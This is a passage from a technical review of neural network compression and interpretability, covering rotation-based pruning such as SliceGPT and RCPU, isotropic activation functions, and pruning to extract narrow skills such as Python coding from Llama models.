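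Accuracy on five common-sense benchmarks depended on the text used to compute the rotations. At 25% slicing, Llama-2 70B's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 69.8% with WikiText-2 and to 73.6% with Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. Brief fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the accuracy of the Alpaca-sliced model to 75.6%. A direction with little energy on encyclopedia articles can evidently matter for answering questions.

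The sliced matrices are ordinary dense matrices, so the savings need no special software. Llama-2 70B, sliced by 25%, ran on three 40-gigabyte GPUs instead of four and took 110 milliseconds per token instead of 125.

Moriello and colleagues explore another use for the ordering of the directions. They rotate the model without deleting anything, so that its coordinates run from most to least energy, and then choose how many to use each time the model runs. A single copy of Llama-2 7B used this way had a perplexity of 8.62 at 25% slicing, compared with 7.50 for a copy sliced to that width in advance. The perplexity was higher partly because they computed each rotation from full-width activations, which differ from those a block receives when earlier blocks use fewer coordinates. Computing the rotations from activations at several widths and then adjusting one matrix per attention block reduced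 the perplexity to 7.92.

### Weighting directions by their effect on the output

The variance along a direction doesn't determine how much the model's output depends on it. Ashkboos and colleagues tried slicing each layer by a different amount, so that every layer lost the same share of its variance. With about 25% sliced away overall, this slightly helped the OPT models but raised the perplexity of Llama-2 7B from 6.84 to 7.63. Oskin found a larger mismatch by turning the vectors that attention heads pass between tokens. A 10-degree turn toward the direction that the model uses to predict the next token did 64 times as much damage as a random 10-degree turn.

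Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, add this dependence to SliceGPT's criterion. For a small change δ in the stream, the KL divergence between the model's old and new predictions is about ½δᵀHδ, where the matrix H describes how sensitive the output is in each direction. They estimate one H per layer by averaging over many tokens. When deleting a single direction u, they minimize

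(uᵀCu)(uᵀHu)

which is the direction's energy times the output's sensitivity to it. If the output were equally sensitive in every direction, this would be the same as SliceGPT's rule. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the output is 200 times as sensitive along (0.71, −0.71) as along (0.71, 0.71). The products are then 0.1 × 200 = 20 and 10 × 1 = 10, so it is better to delete the direction that has 99% of the energy.

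Minimizing the corresponding product for hundreds of directions at once is hard, so Thrash and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of τC + H/τ, where a larger τ gives more weight to energy and a smaller one to sensitivity. They try five values of τ and keep the set of directions with the lowest product. Searching over all values of τ finds the exact minimum for a single direction but minimizes only an upper bound for several, though 10,000 further optimization steps improved the result little. On Llama 3.1 8B, the whole procedure took 74 minutes, compared with 63 for SliceGPT.

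It gave lower perplexity than SliceGPT for all five instruction-tuned models tested, at every level of slicing. The size of the gain depended on the calibration text, which is used to compute C and H. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with 30% of the stream deleted. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 11.8 and an average accuracy of 60.6% on seven benchmarks.

| Calibration text | Method | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
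|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | SliceGPT | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Output-aware | 30.1 | 49.4 |
| RedPajama | SliceGPT | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| RedPajama | Output-aware | 29.6 | 44.0 |

Switching the text from FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) to RedPajama (a broader mixture) lowered SliceGPT's perplexity almost as much as switching to the output-aware method did. However, RedPajama lowered both methods' accuracy, so neither text was better overall. The output-aware method's perplexity depended less on the text, but it was still more than double the unpruned model's.

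The choice of text also affects the original SliceGPT results, for which Ashkboos and colleagues used WikiText-2 both to choose the directions and to measure perplexity. They reported a perplexity of 6.64 for Llama-2 7B at 20% slicing. Thrash and colleagues measured 14.68 for the same method when they used FineWeb-Edu to choose the directions.

### Deleting neurons and rotating afterwards

Rotation can also help when a method deletes neurons. *RCPU* (Haruta, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) removes MLP neurons and whole attention heads, then uses a rotation to repair each block's output. It selects units for removal by multiplying the size of each unit's outgoing weights by the size and the variance of its activity.

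For the repair, they run calibration text through the block and collect its outputs before pruning, Y, and after pruning, Z. They then find the orthogonal matrix Q that brings QZ closest to Y. This standard problem has a direct solution, Q = ABᵀ, where AΣBᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YZᵀ. No nonlinearity follows the block's output matrix, so Q can merge into that matrix without increasing the model's size.

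For example, suppose two neurons always have the same activity a, and one writes along (1, 0) while the other writes along (0, 1). Together they produce (a, a). Deleting the second neuron leaves (a, 0), with a squared error of a². Rotating this output by 45 degrees gives (0.71a, 0.71a) and reduces the error to about 0.17a². Haruta and colleagues also tested a version that multiplies the rotated output by a single number, which would restore the original output exactly in this example.

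An unrestricted least-squares fit could do this too, but it can more easily overfit a small sample of text. On Llama-7B with 30% pruning and 128 calibration samples, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 55.5% with the rotation and 51.7% with least squares. On Llama-2 13B with 512 samples, the averages were closer, at 59.6% and 59.0%.

In that second setting, SliceGPT scored 50.8% and the unpruned model scored 69.0%. About 40% of the gap between SliceGPT and RCPU came from one benchmark of yes-or-no questions, on which SliceGPT did worse than guessing. Haruta and colleagues suspect that errors build up from layer to layer under SliceGPT, whereas their method corrects each layer separately.

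It remains unsettled whether neurons are the better unit to delete, because Thrash and colleagues got the opposite ranking on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At 30% pruning, SliceGPT averaged 54.0%, ahead of four methods that remove parts from inside the blocks. FLAP was the best of those at 51.2%, but it had beaten SliceGPT by 58.4% to 50.8% in the experiments of Haruta and colleagues. The two comparisons used different models and calibration texts. In both, SliceGPT also had extra transition matrices at the same nominal pruning percentage, as Thrash and colleagues acknowledge. This makes RCPU's lead over SliceGPT more impressive and SliceGPT's lead over FLAP less so.

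Other methods combine the two ideas in the reverse order. Haruta and colleagues describe RotPruner and DenoiseRotator, which learn rotations that make a model easier to prune and then prune it.

### Rotating before rounding

Slicing works best when a rotation concentrates the energy in a few coordinates, but quantization methods use the same invariance to spread it evenly, so that no outlier forces the rounding levels far apart. QuaRot, a 2024 method from some of the same researchers as SliceGPT, rotates a model in this way before rounding its weights and activations to four bits. In the earlier example of 999 ordinary coordinates and one equal to 20, a random rotation would typically leave every coordinate between about −4 and 4. Fifteen levels would then be about 0.6 apart instead of almost 3, so far fewer values would round to zero. The nonlinearity inside an MLP can't absorb a rotation,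 so QuaRot rotates the activations that follow it while the model runs. SpinQuant, a later method, learns some of its rotations instead of drawing them at random.

### Energy is not meaning

SliceGPT's directions are principal components, which are chosen to maximize energy and don't necessarily correspond to concepts. Since SliceGPT doesn't subtract the mean, a large coordinate that never changes can dominate the leading component. Principal components are also perpendicular, so they can't separate features in superposition.

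The available tests suggest that principal components are poor units for interpretation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the residual stream of a small model, directions learned by a sparse autoencoder had much higher automated interpretability scores than principal components, random directions or the stream's own axes, although the advantage nearly vanished in the last layer.

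They also tested whether the directions were useful for editing. In a sentence such as "Alice gave a snack to", the model has to supply the right name. They had to change more principal components than dictionary entries to make the model supply a different name.

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) provides a closer comparison. Like PCA, independent component analysis (ICA) finds no more directions than the stream has dimensions, but it chooses the least Gaussian directions instead of those with the most variance. In three language models, classifiers limited to a few coordinates did consistently better with ICA's directions than with principal components. So a method can improve on PCA without using more directions than dimensions, and variance seems to be a worse guide to concepts than non-Gaussianity.

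*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites mixed results for PCA. In one benchmark, PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and steering models, but in other work it beat sparse autoencoders on some tests of locating information.

None of these studies set out to examine the low-energy directions that SliceGPT deletes. Those directions could represent concepts, especially rare ones, because a feature's energy depends on both its strength and how often it appears. A feature with strength 10 on 0.13% of tokens, the share of Arabic in the one-layer model's training text, has an average energy of 0.13, while a feature with strength 1 on half of all tokens has an average energy of 0.5. If these features lay along separate principal components, SliceGPT would delete the rare one first, and perplexity on English text might hardly change.

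## Networks built without preferred axes

SliceGPT can rotate the residual stream but not the neurons inside an MLP, because the nonlinearity there acts on each coordinate separately. George Bird, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, has studied networks with a different kind of nonlinearity:

f(x) = σ(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x and σ is a function of one number, such as tanh, which levels off at 1. Because f changes a vector's length but keeps its direction, it commutes with every rotation R, meaning that f(Rx) = Rf(x), as RMSNorm does. Bird calls such functions isotropic, meaning the same in every direction.

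Bird uses these functions as a control to test whether ordinary activation functions cause features to line up with neurons. They also let Bird rotate a hidden layer freely before deleting parts of it.

### Moving the axes of an activation function

The usual tanh layer applies tanh to each neuron. One can also apply it along any other set of perpendicular directions b₁, b₂, …:

f(x) = tanh(x · b₁)b₁ + tanh(x · b₂)b₂ + …

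If the directions are the neurons' own axes, this is the ordinary function. If they are rotated, the function still has special axes, but these no longer coincide with the neurons. In two dimensions, the three functions shorten a vector of length one as follows:

| Input | Tanh along the neurons | Tanh along the diagonals | Isotropic tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

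Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, used rotated functions of this kind in autoencoders, networks that compress an image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. If the activation function causes features to line up with neurons, the features should follow the function's axes when those axes are rotated; otherwise, they should stay on the neurons.

To isolate the effect of the activation function, Bird avoided other operations that depend on the axes. The networks had no normalization, and Bird trained them by gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam. The smaller networks also had no activation function directly before the narrow layer, so the function could shape the activations there only through training.

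The measure rotates a direction through the plane spanned by two of the function's axes. At each angle, it calculates the share of activation vectors that lie within a cone around that direction. In the main experiment, the cone extended about 26 degrees to each side. If activations cluster along the axes, the share peaks every 90 degrees.

The counts were low before training, but afterward they rose and fell in step with the function's axes. In a network with a ten-dimensional narrow layer, Bird repeated the measurement with two other sets of axes. Random axes gave no signal, and the neurons' own axes gave only a small peak that didn't line up with them. So the activations had aligned with the function's axes, and the neurons had no special role.

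Some networks showed the effect only with a wider cone. Bird also tried functions with more or fewer special directions than usual, and in some of these networks the activations clustered between the directions instead of along them. The function therefore supplies the special directions, but training can place activations either along them or between them. If activations cluster between the directions, each direction would respond to several clusters.

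Bird also looked for axes with a recognizable meaning. On CIFAR, one axis separated ships and airplanes from frogs and horses, which Bird interprets as separating sea and sky from woodland. But Bird picked these examples by hand, and some other axes showed no such pattern.

In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, Bird (2025) compared ordinary tanh with isotropic tanh, which has no preferred axes, in autoencoders that had no other axis-dependent parts. The two functions agree only on inputs that lie along a neuron's axis. Activations tended to gather into separate clusters arranged around the axes with ordinary tanh, but stayed spread out with isotropic tanh. A similar comparison using variants of leaky ReLU supported the same conclusion. In preliminary results, clustering went together with worse reconstruction, so there may be a trade-off between making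 activations easier to sort into discrete features and reconstructing inputs accurately.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that an activation function can cause alignment in small autoencoders. They don't show how much it contributes in a large model, where Adam and normalization also favor certain axes.

### Turning a layer into separate connections

Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, uses the freedom to rotate for compression. Consider a network with three weight matrices:

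W₃ f(W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Bird takes the singular value decomposition W₂ = RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are orthogonal and Λ has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and moves both rotations out of the middle layer:

1. Qᵀ moves back through the first nonlinearity, so W₁ becomes QᵀW₁ and b₁ becomes Qᵀb₁.
2. R moves forward through the second nonlinearity, so W₃ becomes W₃R and b₂ becomes Rᵀb₂.
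3. Only Λ remains in the middle.

The network computes the same output, apart from rounding, but each neuron before the middle layer now connects to just one neuron after it. Suppose W₂ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It scales vectors by 3 along (0.71, 0.71) and by 1 along (0.71, −0.71). Once these diagonals become the axes, two connections with strengths 3 and 1 replace the original four.

The separation applies to the weights, but the neurons are still not fully independent, because the isotropic function scales each one by a factor that depends on the length of the whole vector.

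### Removing and adding neurons

In an ordinary dense layer, a neuron has many incoming connections, and cutting one leaves the rest. After Bird's change of axes, it has only one. Cutting that connection stops the neuron from responding to the input, so removing a connection is nearly the same as removing a neuron.

Only the neuron's bias, a constant b, remains, and it affects the next layer in two ways. It adds b² to the squared length that the isotropic function uses, and it sends a signal through the neuron's outgoing weights. Bird handles the first effect by adding a stored number o to the squared length, so that increasing o by b² preserves the length when the neuron is deleted. The signal varies with the input because the function rescales b along with the rest of the layer's values. One can add the signal's average to the next layer's biases or keep a separate term for it.

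The deleted singular values limit the error from cutting the connections. With isotropic tanh, the vector entering the middle layer is never longer than 1, so cutting every connection with a singular value below θ changes the layer's output by less than θ. The isotropic tanh that follows can't enlarge this change. The next matrix can enlarge it by at most a factor of its largest singular value, so the error approaches zero as θ does.

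Bird tested this without any retraining on networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The networks classified photographs from Caltech256, which has about 256 classes of objects, and CIFAR-100, which has 100. The table shows the effect of removing neurons with the smallest singular values when the average bias signal is passed on:

| Neurons removed | Caltech256: change in output | Caltech256: change in accuracy | CIFAR-100: change in output | CIFAR-100: change in accuracy |
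|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.7% | 0.0 points | 2.6% | −0.1 points |
| 50 | 3.7% | −0.3 points | 14% | −1.2 points |
| 75 | 63% | −11.8 points | 61% | −11.3 points |

The unpruned accuracies were 20.4% and 18.7%, so removing 75 neurons cut each by more than half. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, removing 75 neurons changed the output by 2.3% and accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. A network that distinguishes fewer classes presumably needs fewer directions.

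These results confirm that the method behaves as the theory predicts, but they don't show that it beats other ways of choosing neurons. Bird argues that a direct comparison would be unfair, since rival methods depend on ordinary activation functions and the two kinds of network learn differently. The criterion also depends only on the weights, and a connection with a large singular value may carry a signal that rarely occurs. SliceGPT instead ranks directions by how active they are.

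Networks with isotropic tanh seem to develop many removable neurons. In Bird's CIFAR-10 networks, the singular values split into a group that stayed large and a group that shrank toward zero. When Bird widened the hidden layers from 100 to 1,000 neurons, most of the additional values also shrank toward zero. With ordinary tanh, most values formed one broad group.

Adding a neuron is easier than removing one. A new neuron with a singular value and bias of zero has no effect on the output, whatever its outgoing weights are. But those weights must be nonzero, or the neuron would receive no gradient and never learn.

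Bird combined the two operations in networks that change width during training. Each layer keeps five spare neurons with singular values below 0.95. If there are fewer than five, the network adds some, and if there are more, it removes those with the smallest values. Since all singular values start at 1, falling below 0.95 is an early sign that a connection is weakening. But 0.95 is not close to zero, so the error bound above does not guarantee that removing a neuron at this threshold causes only a small error, and later training has to repair any damage.

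The networks first learned handwritten digits (MNIST), then added pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and then the letters A to J (EMNIST). Their three hidden layers started at random widths between 500 and 2,500. With all three tasks active, the adaptive networks were about as accurate as fixed ones:

| Task | Fixed width | Adaptive width |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Clothing | 85.6% | 85.4% |
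| Letters | 87.3% | 87.3% |

Layers generally grew as tasks were added and shrank when only clothing remained. But in some runs a layer kept growing, so the threshold didn't always produce a suitable width.

### Where the 50% saving comes from

Changing the axes can save memory without deleting any neurons. A matrix between two layers of N neurons has N² weights, but its diagonal version has only N. The method cannot diagonalize two neighboring matrices at once, because each requires its own axes for the layer they share. It can diagonalize every second matrix, while the matrices in between are multiplied by the rotations and stay dense.

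In a network with 2D + 1 matrices of equal size, D become diagonal and D + 1 stay dense. For wide layers, the share of parameters left is close to (D + 1)/(2D + 1). This is two-thirds for three matrices and 60% for five, and it approaches half as the network gets deeper.

Real networks shrink less if their first weight matrix is large. A CIFAR-10 network with six hidden layers of 1,000 neurons shrank by 37.1%, from 8.08 to 5.08 million parameters. A Caltech256 network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons shrank by only 3.9%, because most of its weights connect the 12,288 input values to the first hidden layer. Accuracy changed by less than 0.01 percentage points in every network tested.

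The weights removed by diagonalizing a matrix were already redundant, because the isotropic function makes all rotated versions of the network equivalent. Specifying a rotation of N neurons takes N(N − 1)/2 numbers. Diagonalizing uses one rotation on each side of the matrix, or N² − N numbers in total, which is exactly the number of weights it removes. An ordinary network of the same width doesn't have this redundancy, so a 50% saving over the original isotropic network is not a 50% saving over an ordinary one.

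### What isotropic functions cost

An isotropic function does less to a vector than an ordinary one. With one hidden layer, the network's output is

s · W₂W₁x + s · W₂b₁ + b₂

where s is a single number that depends on the length of W₁x + b₁. The output is a linear function of the input, rescaled by s, plus two fixed vectors, one of which is rescaled too. Bird shows that deeper networks have the same form, with one more fixed vector and one more scaling factor per layer. The formula lets a computer do all the large matrix multiplications in parallel, which is why Bird derives it. But it also suggests that these networks are less flexible than ordinary ones, which can treat each neuron differently.

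Bird credits Ganev and colleagues (2022) with the related result that a hidden layer in an isotropic network needs at most one more neuron than the layer before it. A matrix maps n inputs into a space of at most n dimensions, the bias adds at most one more, and the isotropic function's output stays in that space. After a suitable rotation, one can therefore delete any further neurons without changing the network's output. In an ordinary network, each extra neuron can add a new nonlinear function of the input.

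Bird compared isotropic and ordinary tanh in networks with two to five hidden layers of 500 or 1,000 neurons. These are the best accuracies, in percent, over the eight sizes:

| Data set | Ordinary tanh | Isotropic tanh |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2 | 95.4 |
| EMNIST, A to J | 93.3 | 89.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.8 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.7 | 19.6 |
| Caltech256 | 14.2 | 13.6 |

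Bird emphasizes that isotropic tanh did better in larger networks on the harder data sets. With five layers of 1,000 neurons, it reached 12.4% on Caltech256, compared with 8.4% for ordinary tanh. Much of that gap arose because ordinary tanh got worse as networks grew. The smallest ordinary tanh network still had the best result on Caltech256.

The results leave open whether isotropic functions can compete in practice. Tanh is no longer a common choice for hidden layers, and all the experiments used plain fully connected networks. Bird sketches versions for convolutional networks and transformers but doesn't test them. No general proof shows that isotropic networks can approximate any function, though one exists for a particular isotropic function.

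### Different axes for compression and interpretation

Bird uses different axes for compression and interpretation, although a single set might suit both when every set is available. For compression, Bird uses singular vectors, which depend on what a matrix does to its input. For interpretation, Bird uses independent component analysis (ICA), which finds the least Gaussian axes and so depends on the activations.

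Giving each neuron one meaning can conflict with using few connections, as the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows. Suppose its two inputs are independent and each represents one concept, such as an object's size or brightness. ICA would keep the original axes, so each neuron would have one meaning, but the matrix would need all four connections. Using the singular vectors as axes, which lie along the diagonals, would reduce this to two connections, but both neurons would then mix size with brightness.

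Deleting the weaker connection makes the conflict worse because the network then keeps only the sum of size and brightness, and no later rotation can separate the two. Deleting either concept instead would preserve the other cleanly, but would change the layer's output more on average if both inputs vary equally.

Bird acknowledges this trade-off between interpretability and sparsity, and notes that the two rotations are very unlikely to coincide. A researcher could still use both at different times, rotating a network to its ICA axes to inspect it and back to its singular vectors to run it. After deleting neurons, the researcher can still apply ICA to the directions that remain.

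The ICA proposal needs an extra step, because ICA usually starts by rescaling the data to have the same variance in every direction. Bird does this with batch normalization, which normally treats each neuron separately and so makes the network depend on the axes again. An exact version needs a full matrix at each normalization step, and the version that takes less computation is approximate. Bird presents no experiment on whether the resulting axes are interpretable. Like principal components, these axes can't separate features in superposition.

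### What rotation-invariant comparisons miss

Rotating a network's hidden layers can change what every neuron responds to, but some common ways of comparing networks would not register any difference. One is centered kernel alignment (CKA). It takes two tables of activations, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtracts each column's average. The linear version is then

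CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating Y to YQ doesn't change any of the three terms. This is useful for asking whether two networks represent the same information in the same arrangement, but it says nothing about whether they put that information on the same axes.

Suppose one network represents four images as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and another represents them by the same points rotated 45 degrees. Their CKA is 1, the highest possible score, but no neuron in the first network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the second. If the first network has one concept per neuron, the second mixes two in each, and CKA doesn't detect this difference. Measures that fit a linear map from one network to the other don't detect it either.

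Detecting shared axes requires matching neurons between networks. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) allows matches between groups of neurons as well as single ones. In the example, a pair of neurons in one network matches a pair in the other, but no single neurons match. Many one-to-one matches would mean that the networks' individual neurons correspond, while matches between large groups would mean that the networks share only the space the neurons span.

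In *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), Khosla and Williams compare neurons between networks, even when the networks have different widths. They test whether networks trained from different starting weights converge on similar neurons or on similar spaces with arbitrary axes. They gradually rotate one network's activations and track the matching score, much as Bau and colleagues did with concept labels. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation should make no systematic difference to the score. They conclude that the axes are not arbitrary.

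Khosla and colleagues extended this work to brains in *Privileged Representational Axes in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), they showed that brains and artificial networks can have matching axes as well as carry matching information. The units compared can be single neurons, a network's filters, or voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures).

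Shared axes alone don't show what caused them. *Contravariance Theory* argues that the constraints of a hard task produce them, whereas Bird's experiments suggest that the activation function does. Both could contribute, with the function fixing where the axes are and the task influencing which features align with them. But the task can't be enough by itself, because the hidden layers of a trained isotropic network can be rotated to give different axes with equally good performance. Something else has to make some axes better than others.

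Isotropic networks would therefore be a useful control for these matching experiments. If separately trained ones still matched neuron by neuron, the activation function could not be the reason. Adam might be the reason, since Bird trained the 2026 networks with a variant of it. Training with Muon or plain gradient descent, whose updates don't depend on the axes, would help separate the two explanations.

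## Training a network to put its skills into removable neurons

Bird's isotropic networks have no special axes, so any direction in them can become a neuron and be deleted. The opposite approach keeps the neurons and trains the network to put each skill into its own group of them. Deleting a skill would then only require deleting its neurons.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested how far ordinary networks are from this ideal and whether extra training brings them closer. They wanted to turn a large general model into a small one that keeps a single skill, such as writing Python code.

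### A task whose skills build on one another

They began with an artificial task in which they knew every skill in advance. It uses parity, which is 1 if a list of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input has control bits, which select one or more subtasks, followed by task bits. Every subtask has its own fixed set of task bits, and the right answer is the parity of all the bits belonging to the selected subtasks. Suppose there are three subtasks with three bits each, and the task bits are 101 100 110:

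| Control bits | Bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 010 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | 110 | 2 | 0 |
| 111 | 101 100 110 | 5 | 1 |

The last row combines all three subtasks, which Michaud and colleagues write as {0,1,2}. A network that can already do the simple subtasks has a shortcut, because the parity of all nine bits equals the parity of the three separate answers.

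The shortcut makes a large difference to learning. With four subtasks of four bits each, none of 40 networks learned the 16-bit combination from two billion examples of it alone. When the training data also included the simple subtasks, 27 of 40 learned it. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived, but the result shows that a narrow skill can require broad training. The remaining problem is to remove the other skills the network has learned.

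### Keeping one skill and deleting another

The pruning experiments used networks with two hidden layers, trained on six subtasks in two families. One family consisted of subtasks 0, 1 and 2 and their combination {0,1,2}, and the other of subtasks 3, 4 and 5 and their combination {3,4,5}. The families use different task bits, so a network could in principle handle them with separate neurons. The aim was to keep {0,1,2} and delete {3,4,5}.

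They gave each neuron an ablation score, measured on examples of {0,1,2}:

s = |average loss with the neuron − average loss without it|

They then deleted neurons in order, starting with the lowest score. Scoring neurons one at a time can underrate ones that matter for the task. If either of two neurons is enough, deleting just one changes nothing, so both score zero and the procedure may delete both.

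Accuracy on {0,1,2} fell quickly as they deleted neurons, so they trained the pruned networks for another 1,000 steps on that combination. A network can't learn the combination from scratch in 1,000 steps, so one that recovered its accuracy must have kept much of the mechanism.

Michaud and colleagues deleted as many neurons as they could while still being able to recover 98% accuracy on {0,1,2}. A little more training could then often restore part of the accuracy on {3,4,5}, the unwanted skill. Some neurons had high scores for subtasks in both families, so deleting them would have damaged both.

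The amount of overlap depended on the random seed. In some networks, pruning for {0,1,2} permanently removed {3,4,5}, while in others the two sets stayed entangled. Superposition can force features to share neurons when there are too many features, but ordinary training also does little to separate unrelated skills when the network has room for it.

### A penalty that empties whole neurons

To supply that reason, Michaud and colleagues trained the networks further with a group-lasso penalty. Let θ₁ be the list of all the weights going into and out of the first neuron, together with its bias, and so on for the other neurons. Training minimizes

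loss on {0,1,2} + λ(‖θ₁‖ + ‖θ₂‖ + …)

where ‖θ₁‖ is the length of the first list, the square root of the sum of its squares. To see why this empties whole neurons, compare two ways of placing two weights of size 1 in a pair of neurons:

| Penalty | One weight in each neuron | Both weights in one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 2 |
| Group lasso | 2 | 1.41 |

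Only the group lasso favors putting both weights in one neuron and leaving the other empty. Its penalty also depends on how the weights line up with the neurons' axes. If we rotate the one-neuron arrangement by 45 degrees, so that each neuron gets an equal share of both weights, the penalty rises from 1.41 to 2.

The group lasso also pulls on every neuron's length with the same strength, λ, however small the neuron gets. It therefore shrinks a neuron all the way to zero if added length would reduce the task loss by less than λ per unit. A penalty on squared weights pulls half as hard on a neuron half as long, so small neurons tend to stay small without vanishing.

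Michaud and colleagues trained the network for 10,000 steps with λ = 0.001, using only examples of {0,1,2}. Its dense connections became sparse, and the researchers could delete more neurons without losing {0,1,2}. They could no longer recover {3,4,5} at any level of pruning.

The penalty seems to have helped erase the {3,4,5} skill. In the first experiment, that skill often survived the 1,000 recovery steps, which also used only {0,1,2}. But the recovery training was much shorter, so training only on {0,1,2} might have erased the skill here even without the penalty.

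### Digits and Python code

Michaud and colleagues next compared pruning with two other ways of getting a small specialized network. One is to train it from scratch on the narrow task, and the other is to distill it from a larger network.

For MNIST, the narrow task was to classify only the even digits. The large network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and reached 98.7% accuracy. Each small network had to reach 97%, and the methods were compared by how many neurons and training examples this took. Pruning, both with and without the group lasso, beat distillation and training from scratch. With fewer than 25 hidden neurons, only aggressive pruning reached 97% consistently. It often worked best to delete neurons quickly, accept the loss of accuracy, and then recover it by training without the penalty.

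For language models, the narrow task was to predict Python code. The researchers removed 50–95% of the MLP neurons and 50–90% of the residual stream's coordinates from Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, then trained the pruned models on Python. For a given size and amount of Python data, these models did much better than models trained from scratch or distilled from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. This comparison excludes the data used to train Llama-3.2-1B itself, so it applies to someone who already has a general model.

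The group lasso was less useful here. It allowed more neurons to be deleted before the loss rose, but it slightly worsened the model and required extra training. Pruning without it and then retraining was more efficient overall.

The choice of what to delete also mattered surprisingly little. Removing each neuron in turn would have taken too long, so they estimated its score from the gradient:

ŝ = |θ₁g₁ + θ₂g₂ + …|

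Here the θs are the neuron's weights and each g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. One model had half its neurons and 20% of the stream's coordinates removed, and after 5,365 steps it had recovered the original loss of about 1.3. A model with randomly chosen parts removed had a loss of 1.301 after the same number of steps.

Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has no separate set of Python neurons, at least none that can be found with their scores. The evidence is weaker for the residual stream. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated scores correlated at 0.80 with the true ablation scores for neurons but only at 0.05 for the stream's coordinates, so choosing coordinates by score was close to choosing at random. SliceGPT avoids this problem by rotating the stream before deleting anything.

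The researchers didn't test whether the pruned digit and Python models had lost their other skills, so the evidence that a penalty can remove an unwanted skill comes only from the parity task. They also raise a more basic doubt about the approach. Extracting the relevant skills should be possible if a general model is a large collection of separate skills, but if its abilities come from a single general algorithm, a small narrow model may never match it.

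### Making neurons compete

Other researchers have tried to build the preference for neurons into the network from the start of training. An early attempt was the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used in place of the usual nonlinearity in a transformer's MLPs:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns the coordinates of x into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger coordinates. SoLU multiplies each coordinate by its share. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. SoLU therefore weakens a feature spread evenly over four neurons much more than a feature on one neuron, which it leaves almost unchanged.

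SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a layer normalization after SoLU. Evaluators then looked at the text that activated each neuron most, without knowing which model the neuron came from. The share of neurons that seemed interpretable rose from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in a 64-layer model.

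The added normalization probably undid part of the change, because it can scale a spread-out feature back up after SoLU has shrunk it. For a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", weak activations after the normalization were much more likely to come from unrelated text. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to read while hiding others in small activations. They also later lost confidence in their measure, because a neuron can respond to one concept when strongly active and to many when weakly active.

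Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used a stricter rule and gave the network more capacity. They trained a small five-layer model on children's stories, keeping only the eight most active neurons in each MLP for each token and setting the rest to zero. A language model then described each of 100 neurons and used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples, a test on which guessing would score 0.5.

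| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Most of the gain came from limiting the number of active neurons, since extra width alone helped only a little. Bricken and colleagues had found that neurons stayed polysemantic under such a limit, and the greater width here may explain the better result. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the ordinary model's loss.

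Compressing the sparse layer mixed its concepts together again. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP to imitate it, each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse ones. The sparse model also saves computation only in the output matrix, where it can skip the inactive neurons. It still has to use the full input matrix to compute all 8,192 values and find the largest eight, which stay active.

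### Making neighboring units alike

Topographic training takes its inspiration from the brain, where nearby cells often have similar functions. It arranges a layer's units on a grid and adds this penalty to the loss:

α · (sum of ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² over all neighboring units i and j)

Here wᵢ is the list of weights that feed unit i. The penalty is small when neighbors have similar weights, and α sets its strength.

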